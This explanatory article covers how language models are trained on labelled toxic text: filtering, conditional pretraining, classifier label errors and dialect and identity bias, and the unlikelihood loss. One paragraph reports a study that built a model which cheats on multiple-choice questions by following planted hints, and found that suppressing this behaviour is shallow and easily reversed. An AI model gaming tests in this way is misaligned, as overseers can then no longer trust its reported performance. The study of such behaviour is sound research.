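# Learning what not to write from labelled bad text: unlikelihood training and conditional pretraining

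## What a model learns from bad text, and what would count as learning to avoid it

Unlikelihood training and conditional pretraining are two ways to train a language model on text that its developers do not want it to imitate, such as insults, slurs or accounts of misconduct. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a passage, and it writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time. Both methods keep the unwanted text in the training data and mark it as bad. Unlikelihood training penalises the model for giving the marked text a high probability. Conditional pretraining puts the mark in front of the text as a label, and whoever runs the model later asks only for good text. The usual alternative is to filter out the bad text before training.

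Most of the research concerns toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. In practice, a passage counts as toxic when a program called a classifier rates it toxic. The most common classifier, Perspective API, scores text from 0 to 1. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, ran it over a training corpus of 339 billion tokens and found that 4.14 percent of the samples scored above 0.5. The share was 18 percent in one collection of books and below 1 percent in Wikipedia.

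### Likelihood training

The standard way to train a language model is to raise the probability it gives to the training text. For a passage *x* of *N* tokens, the quantity to raise is

$$\log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

where $x_j$ is the *j*-th token, $x_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under a model with adjustable numbers $\theta$. Suppose a training passage begins "You are such an" and continues with "idiot". If the model gives that token a probability of 0.01, the term in the sum is about −4.6; at a probability of 0.2 it would be about −1.6. Each training step changes $\theta$ a little so as to raise the sum, and since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, other continuations lose what "idiot" gains.

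The formula does not depend on whether anyone should write the passage. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) write in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a model trained this way on toxic documents learns some of the structure of toxic language "by design of the objective". They cite a count in which 4.3 percent of the documents in the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, found that 4.2 percent of GPT-2's own samples scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The match is probably partly luck, since scoring a document is different from scoring a generated sample, but a similar rate is about what we would expect from a model that imitates its training data.

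Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) provide more direct evidence in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They trained GPT-2 further on either toxic or non-toxic documents. Before this training, at least one of 25 unprompted samples was toxic 33 percent of the time. That figure rose to 93 percent after training on toxic documents and fell to 9 percent after training on non-toxic ones.

A model also learns when toxic text tends to occur. Gehman and colleagues collected about 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web and had five models complete them. Toxic beginnings led to toxic completions far more often than harmless ones did. But some harmless beginnings led all five models to write toxic text. These often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of", apparently because such openings often precede toxic text on the web.

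### Four things to do with a bad passage

A developer who finds a toxic passage in the training data has four options.

- **Delete it.** The passage then contributes nothing to training. Developers can make up for the lost text with other text, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did by adding non-toxic samples, or by repeating what remains.
- **Train on it unmarked.** This is what happens by default, and the model learns to imitate the passage like any other.
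- **Train on it with a label.** The model still learns to predict every token of the passage, but a control token or a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" stands in front of it.
- **Penalise it.** Training pushes the probability of the passage's tokens down instead of up. This is the unlikelihood loss.

Deletion is the simplest of these, but it can make a model worse at other tasks. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on differently filtered data. Their strictest toxicity filter removed 39 percent of the documents in a web corpus, and the resulting model did 2.7 percent worse on average at answering questions, most of them unrelated to toxicity. They acknowledge that the loss may come simply from having less training text.

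### Why a label might teach avoidance

It seems odd that a model could learn to avoid insults by learning to predict them. The argument is easiest to follow if one splits the training text into its two sources:

$$p(\text{text}) = p(\text{bad})\,p(\text{text} \mid \text{bad}) + p(\text{good})\,p(\text{text} \mid \text{good})$$

Ordinary training on unlabelled text teaches the model the blend on the left-hand side, so its samples contain bad text in roughly the same proportion as the training data. With labels, the model learns the two distributions on the right separately. If the developer then always starts generation from the good label, the model samples only from the distribution for good text, even though it has also learned what bad text is like and what it tends to occur with.

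On this account, the benefit should appear mainly when the label is present at generation, and it does. Prabhumoye and colleagues trained models with written instructions in front of toxic and non-toxic samples, then tested them with and without the non-toxic instruction. The reduction in toxicity was 54 percentage points larger with the instruction.

A model started from the good label can still write toxic text, because classifiers mislabel some of the training text and because a prompt can make toxic text more likely despite the label. CTRL shows the effect of the prompt. Its developers put a token naming the source before each training text, and Gehman and colleagues compared what the model wrote after the Wikipedia token and after the token for web links. With no prompt, the Wikipedia token gave much milder text. With harmless prompts from the web, at least one of 25 continuations was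 toxic for 44 percent of prompts after the Wikipedia token and 50 percent after the web-links token, so a few words of web prose removed most of the difference. A source label is cruder than a toxicity label, but with either one the prompt also affects what the model writes.

Labelling bad text instead of deleting it might help a model distinguish it from good text and avoid writing it, whereas a model trained on filtered text may have only a vague idea of the difference. The objection is that the labelled model also learns to write toxic text well, and the wrong prompt might make it do so. Experiments are needed to decide between these arguments.

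### Where in training this happens

Developers train modern language models in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Midtraining follows, on a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, and it makes up much of post-training.

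Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pretrained a fully open family of models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained them on 100 billion, including much mathematics and code. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens taught the models to handle long documents. Post-training then used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets a reward for success. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), post-training took 45 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the pretraining amount. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

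Interpreting an experiment requires knowing when the labels were introduced. A model that first gets labels during fine-tuning has usually already learned to imitate a great deal of unlabelled toxic text, while one that gets them from the first training step has only learned from toxic text with labels.

### How researchers measure toxicity

The simplest measure is the average classifier score of a model's samples. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports this average over 4,096 samples from each model. For an ordinarily trained model, it was 0.0141. The average would be the same whether about 58 samples were outright insults and the rest were clean, or every sample scored about 0.014. The first is probably closer to the truth, since the replication study found that most GPT-2 samples scored close to zero, with a long tail of bad ones.

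Gehman and colleagues introduced two measures that look at the tail. Both start from 25 continuations of each prompt.

- **Expected maximum toxicity** takes the worst score among the 25 and averages it over all prompts. It tells how bad the worst output is likely to be.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

For GPT-2 with non-toxic prompts, the two measures were 0.51 and 0.48. The second, toxicity probability, is the chance that at least one of 25 samples is toxic, not the share of samples that are toxic, so it can be near one half for a model that writes only a few toxic samples in a hundred. For example, if 4.2 percent of samples are toxic and the samples are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.958²⁵, or about 66 percent. Both measures rise with the number of samples, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out, so a figure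 for 25 samples is a poor guide to a figure for 10.

Comparing scores across papers is risky for other reasons too, and much riskier than comparing scores within one paper. Korbak and colleagues used a different classifier, Detoxify, and scored samples of up to 128 tokens, while Gehman and colleagues scored samples of up to 20. Even when two papers both use Perspective API, their scores may not be comparable, because its owners can change the underlying model without notice. *Whispering Experts* (2024) gives this as the reason for using another classifier.

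A model could score perfectly on all of these by writing nonsense, so researchers also check that it still predicts ordinary text well. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token on text the model has not trained on. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 13 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 13 tokens. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the loss, which is the same quantity before taking the exponential. In that paper, strongly steering a model away from toxicity by shifting its internal activations made its text less toxic but raised its loss from 2.60 to 2.88, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 13.5 to 17.8.

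### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

"Training on bad text makes models safer" can refer to quite different experiments, depending on what the researchers compared.

Korbak and colleagues trained two models on the same text, including toxic passages, but labelled the text for only one of them. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 without labels and 0.0011 with them. If bad text is going to stay in the training data, labelling it helps.

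Prabhumoye and colleagues trained models from scratch on data with toxic text either labelled or filtered out. Compared with ordinary training, filtering lowered toxicity probability by 17 percent, and labelling with written instructions lowered it by 61 percent. The filter removed only samples with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, so the filtered model still trained on milder cases. It also had no equivalent of the instruction that the labelled model received at generation.

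Li and colleagues trained small models on clean web text, with or without added posts from the forum 4chan, and labelled none of the text. The base model trained with 10 percent 4chan data scored 49.5 for toxicity on a 100-point scale, against 41.4 for the model trained only on clean text. After the same further training on pairs of better and worse answers, the model trained with 4chan data was less toxic, at 27.5 against 38.9. This suggests that exposure to toxic text can make later correction easier, but the experiment doesn't test whether labels help because none of the text was labelled.

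Only the comparison of labelled exposure with filtering shows whether training on marked bad text is better than never seeing it. The other two comparisons show that labels and filtering each improve on ordinary training, but not which of them is better.

Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training either on documents with toxicity labels or on non-toxic documents alone. Toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.44 with labels and to 0.23 with non-toxic documents. But GPT-2 had already trained on 40 gigabytes of web text that included toxic documents, so the experiment doesn't compare training on labelled toxic text with never training on toxic text.

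### Not producing, recognising, and being unable to produce

Success can also mean different things. A model may rarely write toxic text, recognise it well, or be unable to write it, and a method can achieve one of these without the others.

Training data that makes a model better at identifying toxic text often also makes it write more of it. Longpre and colleagues found that heavier toxicity filtering made models write less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it, even after fine-tuning on that task. The models that identified it best were trained on data from which the *least* toxic documents had been removed. Li and colleagues likewise found that adding 4chan data improved detection, while the base model became more toxic up to a 4chan share of 20 percent. Better recognition is therefore at best weak evidence that a model will avoid writing toxic text.

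A model that rarely produces bad text may also still be able to produce it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a version of GPT-2 to prefer non-toxic continuations and then examined its internals. The model had kept its abilities from pretraining but learned to bypass them, and a simple change brought the toxic behaviour back. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, therefore measure how long suppression lasts separately from how well it works at first. They built a model that cheated on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to wrong answers. On questions it got right without a hint, it followed the hint to a wrong answer 70.3 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on honest answers cut this to 5.9 percent, but they found that suppression by such fine-tuning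 was often shallow and easy to reverse with further training.

Filtering pretraining data may leave a model truly unable to do some things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. The same models could still use such information when a prompt supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well against toxicity. They conjecture that precise facts come from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, while being rude takes no special knowledge.

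If that is right, whether a model is unable to produce toxic text is a poor test of any method for reducing toxicity, including filtering. Conditional training doesn't even aim for this. It teaches the model to predict toxic text whenever the bad label comes first, so the model keeps the ability, and the method can only make the model use it rarely.

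## How text gets its label, and who bears the errors

Developers have to decide which text is bad before they can delete it, penalise it or put a label in front of it. Training corpora are too large for people to read, so developers use a classifier, and its errors affect training too.

### From score to label

The developer chooses a classifier, cuts the corpus into units, scores each unit and sets a threshold. Units that score above the threshold get the label "bad", and the rest get the label "good".

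The crudest classifier is a list of forbidden words. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) points out that such lists miss hateful pages that avoid the listed words and remove harmless pages that discuss them. Most toxicity research instead uses classifiers, such as Perspective API, that learned from human ratings of online comments. Korbak and colleagues used a version of Detoxify trained on comments from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), which also proposes ways to measure a classifier's bias without fixing a threshold. Some newer classifiers learn from ratings by a large language model, which cost much less than human ratings. One of these, SafeLM, sorts documents into six levels from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe).

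*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* explains that Perspective's score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how toxic it is. A text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but it may be no worse. An ordinary swear word can therefore score higher than a vicious remark in polite language.

A text's label also depends on how much text is scored at once. Detoxify was trained on short comments, so Korbak and colleagues split documents into sentences and scored each one. For their filtered model, they averaged the sentence scores over each document, which can hide an isolated insult. If one sentence in a document of 50 scores 0.95 and the others score 0.01, the average is only 0.029. Labelling each sentence separately avoids this problem but is still coarse. In "You are such an idiot", only the last word is an insult, but all five words get the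 same label because a classifier trained on whole comments doesn't score each token separately.

Slightly lowering the threshold can change the label on a lot of text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* filtered C4, a large web corpus, at Perspective thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85, 57 and 22 percent of the documents. The strictest filter removed 78 percent of the corpus. Only 0.6 percent of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, so Perspective rated nearly all of the removed documents as more likely harmless than toxic.

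Some developers set a quota instead. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on an open multilingual model, scored whole documents for toxicity and removed the top-scoring 5 percent in each of nine languages. A quota removes the same share however much toxic text there is. If 1 percent of the documents in a language are toxic, at least four fifths of the documents it removes are harmless.

### Why an accurate classifier still produces a mixed bad pile

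Suppose a corpus has 100,000 sentences and 5 percent of them are bad. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90 percent of the bad sentences and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others.

- Of the 5,000 bad sentences, 4,500 go into the bad pile and 500 into the good pile.
- Of the 95,000 innocent sentences, 1,900 go into the bad pile and 93,100 into the good pile.

About 0.5 percent of the good pile (500 of 93,600 sentences) is then bad, and about 30 percent of the bad pile (1,900 of 6,400) is innocent. An error rate of 2 percent makes the bad pile this mixed because innocent sentences outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1.

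In general, if a share *p* of the text is bad, and the classifier flags a share *d* of the bad text and *f* of the innocent text, then

$$\text{innocent share of bad pile} = \frac{(1-p)f}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

$$\text{bad share of good pile} = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Moving the threshold improves one pile and worsens the other. The high and low rows below are based on the assumption that the scores of bad and innocent sentences follow two bell curves of equal width.

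| Threshold | Bad text caught | Innocent text flagged | Good pile that is bad | Bad pile that is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 78% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Low | 98% | 10% | 0.1% | 66% |

As bad text gets rarer, a larger share of the sentences labelled bad are mislabelled. If only 0.5 percent of the sentences were bad, 82 percent of those labelled bad at the middle threshold would be mislabelled.

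The bad sentences left in the good pile also limit what any of these methods can achieve. A model that imitated the good pile perfectly would write about one bad sentence in every 190. In 25 single-sentence samples, it would have about a 12 percent chance of writing at least one bad sentence, compared with 72 percent for a model that imitated the unsorted corpus.

### What readers find in real piles

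A real pile of text labelled bad can be much more mixed than this. Ngo and colleagues wrote short statements typical of racist and nationalist rhetoric and measured the probability a language model gave each statement after the opening of each web document. A high probability suggested that the document expressed similar views. Eleven people from their company then read samples from the pile proposed for removal and the pile to keep, without relying on the scores. They judged 9.43 percent of the sampled documents proposed for removal harmful and 83.16 percent harmless. Another 5.86 percent discussed hateful views without endorsing them, or argued against them. In the sample from the pile to keep, they judged 0.66 percent harmful.

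The method did find harmful text, which was 14 times as common in the bad pile as in the good one. But text that criticised or explained hatred was also about seven times as common there. This error matters because such text might be especially useful for teaching a model what is wrong with hateful text.

SafeLM did worse in an audit reported in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which used SafeLM to choose which documents would get written moral comments during pretraining. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, rescored 975 documents that SafeLM had scored as severe. Opus confirmed 2.7 percent as severe and rated 61 percent benign (level 0 or 1). Typical false alarms were domain registration records, piracy keywords, search-engine spam, safety data sheets and source code.

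SafeLM's scores served its purpose better than the 2.7 percent figure suggests. SafeLM counted every document at level 3 or above as harmful, so a document that Opus moved from 5 to 3 was still correctly labelled. The result for level 3 documents is more worrying. Opus gave 85 percent of them a lower score, which puts them below the threshold for harmful, and level 3 documents made up more than half of everything SafeLM flagged.

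The audit compared one model with another, and no person settled the disagreements. It also covered only flagged documents, so it doesn't measure how much harmful text SafeLM missed. Minder and colleagues set a low threshold to catch as much as possible, but we don't know how well this worked.

### Whose text gets flagged

Classifiers flag some people's harmless text much more often than other people's, so the harm from their mistakes goes beyond wasted text.

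Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced one cause to the training data. In a set of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. Classifiers trained on these comments learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity and gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues then put many identity terms into the same toxic and harmless sentence templates to make 77,000 test sentences, and found that the rate of false alarms varied widely between terms.

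Dialect causes similar errors even when the text doesn't mention identity. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets. They compared errors on tweets in African American English and in white-aligned English, which uses words more typical of white Twitter users. The first classifier wrongly marked 46.3 percent of African American English tweets as offensive, against 9.0 percent of white-aligned ones. The second wrongly marked 26.0 percent of African American English tweets as abusive, against 4.5 percent of white-aligned ones. In one pair of examples, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95 percent.

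The 46.3 percent figure probably rests on few tweets. According to *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021), human annotators had labelled 98 percent of the 4,878 African American English tweets in the first collection as toxic, which leaves roughly 100 harmless ones. The wider pattern is better supported: Sap and colleagues ran both classifiers on a separate collection of 56 million tweets, and both flagged African American English more than twice as often. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a gap in the same direction with classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

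At least some of the toxicity in the original labels for African American English tweets came from annotators who misread the dialect. Sap and colleagues asked new annotators to rate 1,351 tweets. When the annotators learned a tweet's likely dialect, their average rating of whether an African American English tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 for the same tweets, on a scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't rule out that the African American English tweets in these collections were also more toxic than the others.

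Recent audits suggest that the problem persists but depends heavily on the classifier.

- Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, scored 10,000 tweets in each dialect with toxic-bert, a predecessor of the current Detoxify models. The average was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for standard English. Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless, so part of the gap may be real, and the test didn't include the Detoxify model that Korbak and colleagues used.
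- *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image-generation prompts, using versions of the same prompts in several dialects. One filter wrongly flagged 15.58 percent of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.37 percent in African American English and 43.75 percent in Chicano English. But it flagged fewer in Jamaican English than in standard English, and another filter missed more toxic prompts when they were in dialect.
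- Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four pretraining filters on web sentences. A list of sexual vocabulary used to filter C4 flagged 61.4 percent of sentences mentioning women and 47.3 percent of those mentioning men. The figures were 76.8 percent for transgender mentions and 48.5 percent for cisgender ones.

The figures from Stranisci and colleagues cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They show which filters flag sentences about which groups, but not how often an ordinary sentence about women gets flagged. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. But Stranisci and colleagues chose the 500 to include many that the systems disagreed on, so the share for typical flagged text could be quite different.

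Large language models may make fewer of these false alarms. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, asked four of them to judge 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven different groups. When only the group's name changed, the differences in false alarms between groups largely disappeared. The remaining gaps in the full test came mostly from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly way. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites accuracies of roughly 18 to 40 percent for older classifiers on these slurs.

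However, Wang and Song found that two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. These two models' explanations often described the statement about women as personal dislike, but the same words about another group as an attack on that group. If developers used these models to sort training text, more hostility towards women would be labelled good, and the language model would learn to write it when asked for good text.

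Label quality also varies by language. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmful sentences and similar-looking harmless ones. In 51 of the 55 pairs of system and language, the system told them apart less well than a native speaker would. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so their labels there would be close to random.

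### How the errors reach the language model

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) made GPT-2 less toxic in four ways, all of which relied on comments labelled for toxicity. One was further training on non-toxic comments, and the other three used the labels to steer or select the model's output. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, on versions of the same tweets in African American English, and on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

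Harmless text became harder for the models to predict, especially text by or about minorities. With one steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets with identity mentions. As Xu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of another method, perplexity on African American English went from about three times that on white-aligned English to almost 400 times. We can infer little about ordinary use from such an extreme setting, but the gap widened with strength for every method they measured this way.

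Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared continuations from the changed models with those from the original GPT-2, for 50 prompts in each dialect. All the changed models wrote less toxic text, but they strayed from the topic more when the prompt was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues started from a model already trained on unfiltered text, whereas *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* trained models of 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on filtered versions of C4, which is closer to the choice a developer faces before pretraining. The model trained on unfiltered text predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Training on filtered text raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model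 had predicted better than text about European Americans. It also rose more for African American English than for white-aligned English. Even before this filtering, only 0.07 percent of C4's documents were in African American English.

The same errors distort measurements of how well detoxification works. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". Human raters judged that most outputs scoring above 0.75 after strong detoxification were not toxic. This is expected because as a model writes toxic text less often, false alarms make up more of what the classifier flags. Perspective also rated the filtered model's continuations as toxic more often for prompts in African American English than for white-aligned prompts. Human raters saw no clear difference, although they read only 100 samples for each model and dialect.

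Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify both to label the training text and to grade the finished models. A model could therefore score well by avoiding insults, or by avoiding harmless words that Detoxify associates with insults. The large reduction they found in average toxicity probably reflects mostly fewer insults, but confirming this would take a different classifier or human raters.

### False labels and false deletions

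Labelling an innocent sentence as bad may do less harm than deleting it. Korbak and colleagues argue for keeping flagged text in training, partly because filtering reduces the diversity of the data and can amplify social biases. A model trained on a falsely labelled sentence still learns vocabulary, grammar and facts that it would miss if the sentence were deleted. When a dialect makes up less than a thousandth of the corpus, keeping such sentences could noticeably improve how well the model handles the dialect.

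Labelling bad text has much less advantage over deleting it when the model writes. Suppose 1 percent of harmless sentences are in African American English, and the classifier wrongly flags 26 percent of them but only 4.5 percent of the rest, the rates in the second experiment by Sap and colleagues. The dialect's share of the harmless text then falls to about 0.78 percent in the good pile and rises to 5.5 percent in the bad pile. The good pile is the same whether the developer labels the bad pile or deletes it, so a model trained on labelled text and asked for good text will tend to underuse the dialect about as much as a model trained on filtered text.

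Labelling could also do harm that deletion doesn't. When harmless dialect and real insults share a label, the model learns to associate them. Xu and colleagues expect models that generate text from such labels to show the same kinds of bias as the models they tested. If a model writes its own labels as it generates text, a prompt in African American English might make it more likely to produce the bad label and then the insults that usually follow it.

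Neither Xu and colleagues nor Welbl and colleagues trained a model from scratch with toxicity labels, so these arguments lack a direct test. A false label probably harms a model's understanding less than a false deletion does, and harms its writing about as much. Comparing the perplexity of a labelled and a filtered model on harmless African American English would help settle the question about understanding.

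A false penalty is probably worse than either, because it directly trains the model against harmless text. A false alarm does the least harm in the method of Minder and colleagues, where it only adds a needless moral comment to a harmless document, which is why they accepted so many. The best threshold therefore depends on what developers do with the bad pile. They should want a higher threshold if they penalise it than if they label it, even though more bad text will then remain in the good pile.

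### Remedies

Adjusting the threshold won't remove the bias. Ghimire found a gap between the dialects at every threshold except the extremes. A higher threshold reduces false alarms for everyone, but it also lets through more abuse, including abuse aimed at the same groups.

Adding harmless training text that contains the affected identity terms works better. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 such passages from Wikipedia articles, and the total difference in false-alarm rates between terms fell by 29 percent. Adding the same number of random passages made the differences slightly larger, so extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. This fix takes little work, but the developer has to know which terms to balance, and much of the bias remained.

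One way to reduce dialect bias is to correct the human ratings, since telling annotators the likely dialect lowered their ratings by a fifth. Another is to change how the classifier learns. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training, which trains a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from using signs of dialect. They report substantially fewer false alarms on African American English with little loss of accuracy.

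Better instructions may not be enough to correct the errors of language models used as classifiers. Wang and Song gave their models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic. The models still missed more hateful statements about women, and one of them began to miss more about immigrants, whom the definition didn't mention.

Developers could also have a second classifier check the bad pile, which is a small part of the corpus, and keep a sentence there only if both classifiers flag it. In the example with 100,000 sentences, if the second classifier has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, wrongly flagged sentences would fall from 30 percent of the bad pile to about 1 percent. But 450 bad sentences would return to the good pile, making it about 1 percent bad instead of 0.5 percent.

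Real classifiers don't make independent mistakes, however. Wang and Song found that all four of their models got the same sentence wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Two classifiers trained on similar comments would probably share many false alarms, so a second reading would help most if it came from a classifier trained on different data or a person who knew the dialect.

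## Unlikelihood training and loss masking

The most direct use for text labelled bad is to train the model against it. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the unlikelihood loss for this purpose. For each marked token *c*, they add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\log\bigl(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

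Ordinary training minimises −log π, where π is the probability the model gives to the token that came next. The penalty is −log(1 − π), where π is the probability the model gives to *c*. Since 1 − π is the probability that the next token is anything except *c*, minimising the penalty is like ordinary training on the information that something else came next. The penalty is 2.3 when the model gives *c* a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 0.01 when it gives 0.01. A multiplier, α, sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

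### How hard the penalty pushes

A language model computes a score, or logit, $a_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits shows what a training step does. Raising the marked token's own logit changes $p_c$ at the rate $p_c(1-p_c)$, and raising another token's logit changes it at the rate $-p_c p_i$. By the chain rule, the penalty then moves the logits in these directions:

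$$\text{push on } a_c = -p_c \qquad\qquad \text{push on } a_i = +\frac{p_c\,p_i}{1-p_c}$$

Suppose that after "You are such an" only three tokens are possible: "idiot" with probability 0.6, "imbecile" with 0.3 and "optimist" with 0.1. If the training text marks "idiot" as bad, the pushes are −0.6 on "idiot", +0.45 on "imbecile" and +0.15 on "optimist".

Unlikelihood training pushes the marked token down with a strength equal to the token's probability, $p_c$, so the penalty weakens as the token becomes less likely. Gradient ascent, a cruder method, reverses ordinary training by raising the usual loss on the marked token. Its downward push has strength $1-p_c$, which grows as $p_c$ falls.

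| Probability of the marked token | Push from the unlikelihood loss | Push from gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.99 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens the model would almost never write anyway, which can damage the rest of the model for little benefit. The unlikelihood loss pushes only weakly on such tokens. But a token with a probability of 0.01 still appears about once in every hundred opportunities, and at that probability the penalty does little to make it rarer.

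The other weakness is that the penalty contains no information about which alternative is better, so the alternative that the model already ranked highest gains the most probability. If one training step added the pushes above directly to the logits, "idiot" would fall from 0.60 to 0.36, "imbecile" would rise from 0.30 to 0.51, and "optimist" would rise only from 0.10 to 0.13. The chance of an insult would barely change, from 90 to 87 percent. A real training step changes parameters that many tokens share, so the exact numbers would differ. Marking "imbecile" in other passages would help, but only with insults that the bad pile contains.

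This matters less when the training text also supplies a correct next token. If "idiot" is marked as bad and "optimist" is the correct next token, then with α = 1 the combined pushes are −1.2 for "idiot", +0.15 for "imbecile" and +1.05 for "optimist".

### The first use, against repetition

Welleck and colleagues had such correct tokens because they designed the loss to stop models from repeating themselves. They trained a model on about 100 million words of Wikipedia and had it continue passages by always choosing the most probable next word. One continuation became a long string of the word "Portuguese", and 44.2 percent of four-word sequences in the continuations overall were repeats, compared with 0.6 percent in human text.

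They applied the penalty in two ways.

- **Token-level.** At each position in the training text, the loss penalises every word that has already appeared in the passage, except the word that really comes next. This cut repeats to 28.3 percent.
- **Sequence-level.** The model writes its own 100-word continuations, and the loss penalises each word that belongs to a repeated four-word sequence. This targets mistakes that the model makes but human authors rarely do. It took only 1,500 further training updates, about half of which used the earlier loss.

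Together they reduced repeats to 5.8 percent, or 1.3 percent with beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable. Perplexity rose slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 82 percent of the time.

Precise marking explains only part of this success. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random tenth of the words in the model's own continuations, repeats still fell from 42.9 to 25.3 percent on their validation text, more than half the reduction they got on the same text by marking the actual repeats. Repetition also comes largely from always picking the most probable word. When the original model picked at random from the more probable words, only 1.5 percent of four-word sequences were repeats.

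### From repeated words to whole replies

A program can spot repetition without human labels, but spotting replies that contradict something said earlier does need them. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied unlikelihood training to such contradictions in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They started from a dialogue model trained on Reddit and used pairs of sentences labelled as consistent, unrelated or contradictory. They trained the model as usual on the consistent and unrelated replies, and used a loss that penalised every token of the contradictory ones.

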